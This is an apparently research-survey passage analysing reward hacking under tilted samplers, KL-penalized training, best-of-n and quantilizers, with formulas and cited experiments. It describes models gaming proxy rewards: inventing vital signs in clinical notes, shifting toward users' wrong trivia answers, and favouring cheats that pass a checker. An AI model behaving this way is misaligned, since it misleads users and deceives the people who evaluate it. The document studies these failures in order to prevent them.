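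*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), start from the formula for r(y) derived above, which expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Developers can therefore fit those probabilities directly to people's choices between pairs of answers. The unknown Z cancels because only the difference between the two rewards matters.

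Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. As a stand-in for true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak constraints, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The largest model showed little or no overoptimization when trained with IPO, one of the two related methods.

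These results apply less directly to an exact sampler. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the fact that comparisons between a limited number of answers don't determine the probabilities of most other answers. A model could fit all the comparisons well and still be far from any sensible tilted distribution.

### Did these runs reach the target?

A defender of samplers can reply that none of this evidence comes from an exact sampler. Two methods with the same optimal model can produce very different models during training. Most of the runs by Gao and colleagues had no KL penalty, so they were training toward a model that only maximizes reward, and they stopped before reaching it.

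The reply has some merit. In the experiment with penalties, the KL divergence levelled off only when the penalty was fairly strong, so the runs with weaker penalties were still changing when they ended. Even a run that has levelled off may be stuck at a distribution other than the tilted one. In the runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as it would if the model moved through tilted distributions with a steadily rising β. This is only weak evidence that the model did so, because many other kinds of steady drift would produce the same growth.

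More recent work avoids the problem by skipping the training. Aouad and colleagues tested policy tilting alongside best-of-n, and the same scaling law fitted both. They also prove a ceiling on the gain in true reward, in a simplified model where the true rewards of answers are independent and follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The ceiling holds for any policy that learns about true reward only from the comparisons, including an exact sampler. It does not imply that true reward must fall.

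Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show that a tilted distribution can choose wrong answers far more often than the original model. They gave a language model trivia questions along with a message in which the user expressed belief in a wrong answer. They allowed only two responses, the correct answer and the user's, so they could read both probabilities from the model and calculate the tilted distribution exactly. For the proxy reward, they separately prompted the same model to act as a judge and reward agreement with the user. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. At β = 4, the tilted distribution chose it 37.7% of the time.

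This was a small test with 58 questions and a deliberately bad judge, and a lower β would have done less harm. But it involved no training run, so incomplete training cannot explain the result. The reply also applies to GFlowNets, which may stop short of their targets too. If a GFlowNet hacks its reward less than its target distribution would, its advantage comes from failing to match the target, and the theory of reward-proportional sampling gives no reason to expect that failure to be safe.

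## How much probability does a sampler give to answers the reward overrates?

If a sampler matches its target distribution, the share of overrated answers in its output depends on how often the base model writes such answers, how far the reward overrates them, and how sharply probability rises with reward. That share can be negligible or close to 100%.

### Rare answers with inflated scores

Suppose the base model writes a bad answer with probability ε. The good answers all earn the same proxy reward, and the bad ones earn γ more because of an error. Tilting multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(βγ), so

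odds of a bad answer = ε·exp(βγ) / (1 − ε)

If the base model writes one bad answer in a thousand (ε = 0.001) and γ = 1, the shares are:

| β | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad answers | 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% | 99.97% |

The share passes one half when β = log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ, which is about 6.9 here. Because of the logarithm, this threshold rises slowly as bad answers become rarer. If only one answer in a million were bad, it would be 13.8, and an error twice as large would bring it back to 6.9. A limit on the KL divergence would have to be below about 2.8 to keep the share below one half. That is less than half the divergence Gao and colleagues calculated for best-of-1,000.

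An unrestrained maximizer would give a bad answer every time, so the sampler is better at any β. But at β = 15, the sampler avoids a bad answer only three times in 10,000. Best-of-n returns a bad answer more than half the time once n reaches 693.

The good answers tie in this example, so tilting has no benefit to set against the harm, as it did in the sorting example.

### Why checking typical answers misses the error

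Dandapanthula and colleagues use this model to study how experts could correct an AI judge before anyone trains against it. In their version a good answer has a true reward of 0, a bad one has −1, and K different bad answers share the probability ε.

The judge looks accurate on the base model's answers. With the numbers above, its mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)², or 0.004. An expert who reads 100 of those answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing a bad one.

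Seeing a few of the bad answers may not be enough, because in the model an expert's label corrects the judge's score for only that one answer. Suppose there are 100 bad answers and experts have corrected the scores of 99. At β = 10, the sampler produces the remaining one 18% of the time, although the base model produces it once in 100,000 attempts. Experts would have to read about 520,000 of the base model's answers, on average, to find all 100. The assumption that each label corrects only one score is pessimistic, since an expert who spots one invented fact can usually tell the judge to penalize all invented facts.

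Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labeling the answers that optimization is likely to favour. Their method, envelope sampling, weights each answer by the highest probability it has under any distribution tilted by a reward close to the judge's. In practice, they draw answers from a model already optimized against the judge and keep the rarer ones more often. In the simple model, this cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly 1/ε, or 1,000 in the example.

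### Invented vital signs and agreeable answers

One test used a model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A second model, the judge, scored each note for completeness and gave credit for recording vital signs. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The model's note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures that nobody had mentioned, and the judge gave it full marks. GPT-5.6 Terra, which stood in for a physician reviewer, counted six invented values.

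Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers had another model rewrite the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes, and then trained the note-writer against the corrected judge using DPO. The results after 128 updates depended on where the eight notes came from:

| | Notes with 3 or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
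| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the base model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The 19.8% is an imprecise average of three runs, with a 95% interval from 4.7% to 42.2%. An earlier experiment with different models gave similar results in a single run of 1,600 notes per condition. Training against the uncorrected judge raised the rate from 0.8% to 22%. Correcting the judge on the base model's notes lowered the rate only to 17%, while correcting the judge on envelope samples lowered it to 0.2%.

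Taking labels from an optimized model's output may matter more than the special weighting. In a comparison after 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs when the labels came from the base model, compared with 4 for envelope samples and 1 for ordinary samples of the optimized model. But the envelope did better than ordinary samples in simulations where the judge overrated some bad answers much more than others.

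The trivia experiment, whose judge rewards agreement, is closer to the formula because it involved no training run. The researchers repeated it at several values of β. The last row below applies the formula with ε = 3.1%, the model's original error rate, and γ = 0.75, chosen to fit the results.

| β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, tilted distribution | 3.1% | 6.4% | 12.6% | 37.7% | 89.5% |
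| Wrong answers, formula | 3.1% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 39.0% | 92.8% |

The formula fits well even though it treats 58 different questions as one. Labels on the base model's own answers hardly helped, and after 256 of them the error rate at β = 4 was still 33%. The same number of envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%, below the rate before any tilting.

### How errors become lost true reward

Not every error in a reward is harmful. Write N(y) for the error on answer y, meaning its proxy reward minus its true reward. Since exp(β·proxy) = exp(β·true)·exp(β·N), the tilted distribution for the proxy is

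π_proxy(y) ∝ π_true(y)·exp(β·N(y))

where π_true is the tilted distribution for the true reward. A sampler with a flawed reward is therefore the ideal sampler, tilted a second time toward the answers with the largest errors. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for the true reward this costs. It is equivalent to

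loss = −Cov( true reward, exp(β·N) / E[exp(β·N)] )

with the covariance and the average E both taken under π_true. An error that is the same for every answer cancels out. Errors unrelated to quality cost nothing either, because the covariance is zero. The sampler loses true reward when the largest errors tend to fall on the worse answers.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with β. That describes the weights exp(β·N) better than the loss, which cannot exceed the range of true rewards. In the example with one bad answer in a thousand, the loss grows almost exponentially while bad answers are still rarely sampled, then levels off near 1.

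They also prove that a proxy with a small average error on the base model's answers leads to a small loss, up to a constant. The constant can be as large as β·exp(2β·m), where m is the largest reward in absolute value. In the same example with β = 10, this worst-case constant would allow a loss of about 10 million, although the largest possible loss is 1. A small average error on typical answers therefore guarantees very little when β is large.

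Averaging the rewards from several reward models can help. As more models are added, the sampler approaches the one that their expected reward would give, so errors that differ from model to model cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove errors the models share, so if every model overrates confident answers, the averaged reward will too.

These calculations assume that training reaches the tilted distribution, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it often falls well short. In tests on summarization and safety, PPO, its widely used relative GRPO, and DPO all earned much less proxy reward than the tilted distribution would at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to the tilted distribution. A trained model may therefore exploit an error more or less than the formulas predict for its β.

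### When cheats and honest answers tie

The case for sampling is strongest when cheats and honest answers get the same reward. Suppose a checker gives 1 to every answer that passes and 0 to the rest, and 1 in 100 of the base model's passing answers is a cheat. Tilting preserves the ratio of probabilities between equally rewarded answers, so cheats remain 1% of passing answers at any β. If 20% of the base model's answers pass, cheats start at 0.2% of all answers and never exceed 1%.

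As β grows, the tilted distribution approaches the one produced by sampling from the base model until an answer passes. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model. Without a KL penalty, every other mixture of passing answers earns the same perfect score, including a model that always repeats a single cheat.

Training determines which of these a maximizer ends up with. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified version of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, without a KL penalty. In this model, the kind of correct solution that starts out most likely eventually gets all the probability, even though it earns no more reward than the others. If the honest answers are all of one kind, they start with 99% of the passes and training eliminates the cheat. If they are spread evenly over 200 approaches, each starts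 with about 0.5%, so the cheat, at 1%, ends up with all the probability. The analysis ignores how training a real network on one kind of answer affects the others, so actual runs may differ. Still, an unpenalized maximizer might do better or worse than the sampler here for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as how many approaches the honest answers are spread over.

The sampler has an advantage specifically over that kind of maximizer. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target distribution as the sampler, and best-of-n also keeps cheats at 1% of passing answers if it breaks ties at random.

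The protection also depends on how often the base model cheats compared with how often it solves the task honestly. On a very hard task, it might succeed honestly once in 10,000 attempts and cheat once in 1,000. Cheats would then make up 91% of its passes, so a sampler with a high β would cheat about nine times in ten.

A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, and Dymetman argues that strong pressure to pass then pushes it toward a few passing answers. In one of his examples, three of five possible answers pass. One candidate model passes 93% of the time and closely follows the filtered model's mixture. Another passes 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of its probability. Once β exceeds about 16, the second model has the higher KL-penalized reward. If that single answer were a cheat, the second model would lack the protection that comes from following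 the mixture.

Removing the base model from the target has a similar drawback. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability the model currently gives it, and shows that this leads to sampling in proportion to reward. With a pass/fail reward, every passing outcome then becomes equally likely, so the share of cheats depends on how many different ways of cheating there are rather than on how often the base model cheats.

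### When bad answers outnumber good ones

As with the 1,000 broken programs in the sorting example, poor answers can together get most of the probability when a sampler's target leaves out the base model, even if the reward ranks every answer correctly. Suppose ten good answers have a reward of 10 each, and a million poor ones have a reward of 0.01 each. The rewards total 100 for the good answers and 10,000 for the poor ones, so a sampler that draws answers in proportion to reward gives a poor answer about 99% of the time. A maximizer would always choose one of the good ones.

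This problem is extreme for text because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes a GFlowNet that has just written the best possible sequence and must either stop or continue. It compares the reward for stopping with the total reward of everything it could still write. For proteins, which use 20 amino acids, five more steps allow at least 3.2 million continuations. Even if the finished sequence had 1,000 times the reward of each continuation, the model would stop there at most 0.03% of the time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three more tokens allow 125 trillion continuations.

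The usual way to suppress the poor answers is to raise rewards to a power β. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) describes powers of 3 to 10 as common. This also amplifies errors in the reward. Suppose the example also contains a worthless answer with a proxy reward of 20.

| | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten good answers | 1% | 67% | 56% | 1% |
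| A million poor answers | 99% | 7% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| One overrated answer | 0.2% | 27% | 44% | 99% |

At β = 1, poor answers get most of the probability and the overrated answer gets little. At β = 10, the overrated answer gets nearly all of it. The sampler mostly gives good answers only in a range between these values, and finding that range requires some knowledge of both the number of poor answers and the size of the worst error.

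Trained GFlowNets can sample either low-reward objects or some high-reward objects more often than their rewards warrant. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* reports that they often produce low-reward objects more frequently than proportional sampling would. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) notes that training can instead concentrate on the high-reward regions that are easiest to reach, and *QGFN* (2024) notes that raising the reward to a high power can cause mode collapse. Jiralerspong and colleagues propose a training rule that gives up exact proportional sampling to limit how much the rewards of many mediocre objects can add up.

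Including the base model in the target largely avoids this problem, but it helps less against a bad answer that reads like a good one.

### When the reward has extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that are rare but enormous. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how quickly very high values become rare among the base model's answers. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential in x. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

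Kwa and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, has a finite average, and depends only on the finished text. Under these assumptions, a model can exceed any level of proxy reward while staying within any limit on the KL divergence, however small. If the true reward is light-tailed, any advantage such models have over the base model in true reward vanishes as the limit approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

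Suppose the chance that a base model's answer has a reward above x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. One model copies the base model 99% of the time and otherwise gives answers with rewards above 1,000. Its average reward is about 15 higher than the base model's, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.15. A second model copies the base model except once in 100,000 attempts, when it gives an answer with a reward above a million. Its average reward rises by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. Raising the threshold further while keeping the same gain can make the divergence as small as we like. If the extreme rewards are errors, both models are almost exactly as good as the base model, despite their higher average rewards.

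The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training won't necessarily find them. An exact sampler of the tilted distribution would do worse than these models. With a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(β·r) is infinite for every positive β, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist. Real answers have a limited length, which keeps the average finite, but a few extreme answers can dominate it. At β = 1, an answer with a reward of 1,000 has its base probability multiplied by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, before normalization. The sampler would give such answers almost every time, whereas the model in the example gives them 1% of the time.

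A sampler that multiplies the base model's probability by the reward is much safer than one that multiplies it by the reward's exponential. With the 1/x³ tail, multiplying by the reward raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a million. Cubing the reward removes this protection, because the average of the cubed reward is infinite, like the average of the exponential. So the choice between using the reward and using its exponential can matter more than the choice between a sampler and a maximizer with a KL penalty.

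More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal model's true reward rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit. This is because, by the covariance formula, independent errors don't reduce the true reward at a given β. Suppose true rewards and errors follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. At β = 1, the sampler's average proxy reward rises by 5. Its average true reward rises by 1, as much as it would without errors. But the errors increase the model's KL divergence from the base model, from 0.5 to 2.5.

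Independence between a proxy's errors and the quality of the answers is a strong assumption. A proxy could be right on average at every level of quality but much noisier for mediocre answers than for excellent ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to mediocre answers whose errors happened to raise their scores, and optimizing harder for the proxy would eventually stop improving the answers.

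Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, based on networks with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2. The scores looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Giving the highest-scoring sequence as 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13, whereas the theorem describes large gains at a small divergence.

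These tests are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but they don't rule out ordinary reward hacking. A sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss an error that affects one answer in a million, and a sampler can exploit such an error even if no reward exceeds 1. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the best explanation is that the errors depend on quality, meaning that the answers a proxy overrates most tend to be ones people would dislike.

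## Against which reward errors is a sampler provably robust?

The strongest theoretical case for samplers comes from worst-case theorems, which guarantee a minimum true reward under every reward error in some set. Hu and colleagues cited one of these theorems to support their claim about GFlowNet fine-tuning.

### Robustness from an entropy bonus

That theorem comes from Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They study reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting randomly. They imagine an adversary who looks at the policy and then replaces the reward r with an altered reward r̃ from a limited set. For a single choice, and a bonus with a weight of 1, the set contains every r̃ with

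Σ exp( r(y) − r̃(y) ) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all possible choices. The lowest expected reward the adversary can inflict on a policy equals its original expected reward plus its entropy. Training with an entropy bonus therefore maximizes the worst case.

Their simplest example has two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy with the bonus takes the first action 73% of the time. The worst altered reward gives both actions 2.31, so the policy earns at least 2.31 under every reward in the set. But it earns only 1.73 under the original reward. The original reward is not in the set, because setting r̃ = r makes the sum 2.

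No term in the sum can exceed 1, so r̃ must be at least as high as r for every action. If r is the proxy and r̃ the true reward, the set contains no case in which the proxy overrates an action. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues point out in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) that the method is robust only to increases in reward. They fix this by measuring randomness relative to a reference policy.

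Eysenbach and Levine also tested entropy bonuses on simulated control tasks. A robot arm trained with an entropy bonus learned several routes for pushing a puck to a goal, and often still got it there after they added an obstacle. An arm trained without the bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. This is good evidence that variety helps when the environment changes. Their test of altered rewards is less informative, because the worst-case reward was r − log π, whose expected value is exactly what the entropy-trained policy had learned to maximize.

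### Adding the base model

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a more general result. For any concave objective, such as expected reward minus a convex penalty, the best policy is also optimal for some worst-case reward. An adversary chooses this reward and is penalized for departing from the original one. With an entropy bonus, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially.

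For language models, the useful version of the robustness guarantee includes a KL penalty. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) derived an early form of this guarantee for single choices, and Brekelmans and colleagues worked out which reward errors it covers. The guarantee holds because a KL divergence is never negative.

Let N(y) again be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward of answer y. Tilting the base model by N gives the distribution π_N(y) = π₀(y)·exp(β·N(y))/Z_N, where Z_N is the average of exp(β·N) under the base model. For any model π,

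KL(π ‖ π_N) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − β·E_π[N] + log Z_N ≥ 0

and therefore

E_π[N] ≤ (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1/β)·log Z_N

The left side is the average overstatement in the model's answers. Suppose the adversary may choose only errors with Z_N ≤ 1. The last term is then zero or negative, so the average overstatement cannot exceed (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π₀). The adversary can reach this limit by choosing N = (1/β)·log(π/π₀), which makes π_N equal to π and Z_N equal to 1. So

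E_π[r] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π₀) = the lowest value of E_π[r − N] over all N with E_π₀[exp(β·N)] ≤ 1

The left side is J(π), the KL-penalized objective. Since the tilted distribution maximizes J, it has the highest worst-case true reward of any model. The base model's J is its average proxy reward, because its KL divergence from itself is zero. So if the real error lies in the set, the tilted distribution's true reward is at least the base model's average proxy reward.

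The sampler can still have a lower true reward than the base model. Setting π = π₀ in the inequality shows that no error in the set overstates the base model's answers on average, so the base model's true reward is also at least its average proxy reward. The worst error makes all answers equally good, which Brekelmans and colleagues call indifference, so the sampler and the base model then have the same true reward. Every policy is optimal for this worst-case reward, so for single answers it means little that the sampler is.

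### Which errors are in the set?

Suppose the proxy overstates some answers by γ, and the base model writes one of them with probability ε. These answers alone contribute ε·exp(βγ) to the average of exp(β·N), and no other answer can contribute a negative amount. The error can be in the set only if

γ ≤ log(1/ε) / β

This gives the following limits on γ:

| | ε = 1 in 10 | ε = 1 in 1,000 | ε = 1 in a million |
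|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| β = 15 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| β = 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

The set allows larger errors on rarer answers, but the limit grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/β. The bottom row corresponds to the penalty coefficient of 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example. At that setting, an error of 0.02 on a one-in-a-million answer is too large to be in the set. Reward hacking usually involves large errors on answers that the base model rarely writes, and these errors fall outside the set once β is high.

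Being below the limit is necessary but not quite sufficient. If the proxy overstates some answers and is right about the rest, the average of exp(β·N) is always above 1. To be in the set, an error must also understate some answers. We can get around this by subtracting a constant from the proxy, which leaves the tilted distribution unchanged but lowers the guarantee. The same inequality then gives a bound for any error at all:

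true reward of π ≥ J(π) − (1/β)·log E_π₀[exp(β·N)]

If the reward is overstated by γ with probability ε, the deduction from the guarantee is small when γ is well below the limit in the table, and roughly γ minus the limit when γ is well above it.

In the sorting example, the proxy overstates the fake's reward by 4, and the base model writes the fake 1% of the time. The limit is 4.6 at β = 1 and 1.15 at β = 4. The theorem guarantees a true reward of 1.95 at β = 1 and 0.11 at β = 4. The actual rewards are higher, at 2.41 and 1.07, because the worst case allows for more harmful errors than this one. The base model's true reward is 2.09, so the sampler improves on it at β = 1, but the theorem does not guarantee an improvement at either β.

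Robustness in these theorems therefore comes from keeping β low. Eysenbach and Levine likewise found robustness only when the entropy bonus was relatively large. The theorem also does not favour samplers over maximizers with a KL penalty. The inequality holds for any model π, however it was trained, including a PPO model that has not converged and the distribution produced by best-of-n. A GFlowNet or a maximizer that reaches the tilted distribution gets the highest guarantee at that β.

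### Tests on language models

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues tested the KL version on text in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025). For each prompt, they drew 128 answers from a model with 7 billion parameters and sampled one from a tilted distribution over those answers. They used five reward models as proxies and a sixth as the gold measure, on three sets of prompts. According to the gold model, the tilted sampler beat best-of-128 in 1.4% to 42.3% of comparisons, depending on the proxy and the prompts. In 10 of the 15 combinations, it had a lower win rate than choosing an answer at random.

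Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the real errors may have been outside the set, but they did not check this. Something other than the theoretical target probably also affected the results. As the KL coefficient approaches zero, a tilted sampler turns into best-of-n, so its win rate should approach 50%. Yet they reported poor results at every coefficient they tried, down to 0.0001 (β = 10,000 in the notation used here). One possible cause is that the method counted the base model's probabilities twice, once in drawing the 128 answers and again in weighting them. That would favour short answers, to which the base model tends to assign higher probability, but it would not explain the results at the smallest coefficients.

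In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, replacing the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus adjusted for length. At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, all three models overoptimized at every bonus size they tried. Lower learning rates stabilized the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized and never beat the model it started from.

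Entropy rose during the runs that overoptimized and fell during the stable ones. Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty pulls a drifting model back toward the base model, whereas an entropy bonus rewards it for making its own answers less likely. They trained each configuration only once, so the differences between model sizes may be partly noise.

The set of covered errors suggests a further reason for these failures. Without a base model, the reference is a uniform distribution over all texts, so for gibberish as a whole ε is close to 1 and log(1/ε) is close to zero. A reward model can therefore overstate the reward of gibberish only slightly before its error falls outside the set. But a reward model trained on comparisons between sensible summaries has had little chance to learn how bad gibberish is.

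### Penalties that cover larger errors

The choice of penalty determines which reward errors a model can withstand. A KL penalty gives no guarantee against the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, because those errors make the average of exp(β·N) infinite.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the new model's average density ratio. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell as the model moved to rarer and more extreme answers, but the order-2 Rényi divergence rose from 11.5 to 18.4, so limiting it would prevent the move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit also limits the rise in reward for a broad class of heavy tails, although the power-law tail in this example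 is heavier than those the proof covers. In their experiments with language models, the proxy and gold rewards agreed more closely under higher-order Rényi penalties than under a KL penalty.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also argue that KL penalties are too weak. Their small change to DPO adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence (the average density ratio minus 1), and they prove that this limits overoptimization. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the results.

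A chi-squared penalty allows much larger errors on rare answers. With a penalty of (1/β)·χ², overstating the reward by γ on answers with probability ε lowers the guarantee by at most εγ + βεγ²/4. For γ = 2, ε = 0.001 and β = 15, this bound is 0.017, compared with 1.54 under a KL penalty. But the chi-squared penalty discourages rare good answers as strongly as rare bad ones, so the model gains less from an accurate reward.

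This penalty also provides a better argument for samplers that multiply the base model's probability by a positive reward. The best model under the penalty has a density ratio that rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, so such a sampler is the exact optimum when β is 2 divided by the base model's average reward. In the sorting example, this sampler writes the fake 1.9% of the time and has a true reward of 2.30, less than the exponential sampler's 2.41 at β = 1. But its guaranteed true reward is 2.17, above the base model's 2.09. A maximizer with the same chi-squared penalty would have the same guarantee.

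Other researchers start with the reward errors they want to withstand and explicitly build an adversary from them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL limit only narrows the range of models over which a flawed reward is optimized, and that correcting the reward is more direct. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against the worst true reward consistent with its assumptions about the proxy, and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic, then trains language models on it with PPO. It found that a KL penalty was no longer necessary, so even an unpenalized maximizer could avoid reward hacking with that reward.

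## Does the safety guarantee of quantilizers carry over to reward-proportional samplers?

A KL penalty protects against a reward error only if the error is small relative to the rarity of the affected answers. The guarantee for quantilizers covers errors of any size. A quantilizer ranks the answers of a trusted base distribution by proxy reward and draws one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, suggests human behaviour as a base distribution, so that the system would act like a compromise between a person and a maximizer. For a language model, the base model can serve as the base distribution.

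### The guarantee and its proof

A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10%. It never gives an answer from outside that group, and it gives each answer inside the group ten times as often as the base model does. In general, the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is 1/q above the cutoff and zero below it. Answers exactly at the cutoff share the leftover probability, which never takes their ratio above 1/q. So for every answer

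π(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q

Now let c(y) be any cost that the proxy leaves out. It can be zero for some answers but never negative. Then

E_π[c] = Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q)·c(y) = E_π₀[c]/q

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base model's. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which answers cause it. Suppose one in a million of the base model's answers would cause a million dollars of damage, an average of one dollar per answer. A 0.1-quantilizer then causes at most ten dollars of damage per answer on average, however high the damaging answers score on the proxy.

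The cost can also be the amount by which the proxy overstates an answer's true reward. In the sorting example, the proxy overstates the fake's reward by 4 and the base model writes the fake 1% of the time, so the base model's average overstatement is 0.04. A 0.1-quantilizer has an average proxy reward of 3.1, so its average true reward is at least 3.1 − 0.04/0.1 = 2.7. The table gives the actual results.

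| q | Correct | Nearly right | Broken | Fake | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 30% | 50% | 19% | 1% | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 0% | 2% | 2.56 |
| 0.31 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 2.90 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2.70 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

A quantilizer can overoptimize too. At q = 0.01, it always writes the fake, which is within the guarantee's limit of 100 times the 1% base rate, or 100%.

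Taylor also proved that quantilizers maximize expected proxy reward among models that keep the expected value of every non-negative cost within 1/q times its value under the base model. One such cost is 1 for a single answer y and 0 for all the others. Its expected value is the probability of y, so π(y) can be at most π₀(y)/q. The same cap applies to every answer. Expected proxy reward is therefore highest when the answers with the highest proxy reward get as much probability as the cap allows until the probabilities sum to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns them.

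At β = 1, the tilted sampler writes the fake 5.06 times as often as the base model, which is its largest density ratio. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio (q = 0.20) also writes the fake 5% of the time, but it writes correct code the rest of the time, so its true reward is higher (2.85 compared with 2.41). However, the quantilizer moves further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 1.2 compared with 0.2. Raising β to 2.5 gives the tilted sampler about the same KL divergence. It then earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer (3.17 compared with 3.05), but it writes the fake 26% of the time and its true reward falls to 2.12.

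### Density ratios of maximizers and samplers

The proof relies only on the quantilizer's cap on the density ratio, so any method with such a cap has a similar guarantee. Best-of-n has one, even though it picks the highest-scoring answer. It can return an answer y only if y is among the n draws, which has probability at most n·π₀(y), so its density ratio never exceeds n. Best-of-10 therefore has the same guarantee as a 0.1-quantilizer. By Taylor's result, the quantilizer should get more proxy reward under this cap. If no two answers tie, it outranks 95% of the base model's answers on average, compared with 91% for best-of-10. But best-of-10 needs only ten draws, while an approximate quantilizer could draw 1,000 answers and pick one of the best 100 at random, which also keeps every density ratio at 10 or below.

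For the tilted distribution, the ratio is

π(y)/π₀(y) = exp(β·r(y)) / E_π₀[exp(β·r)]

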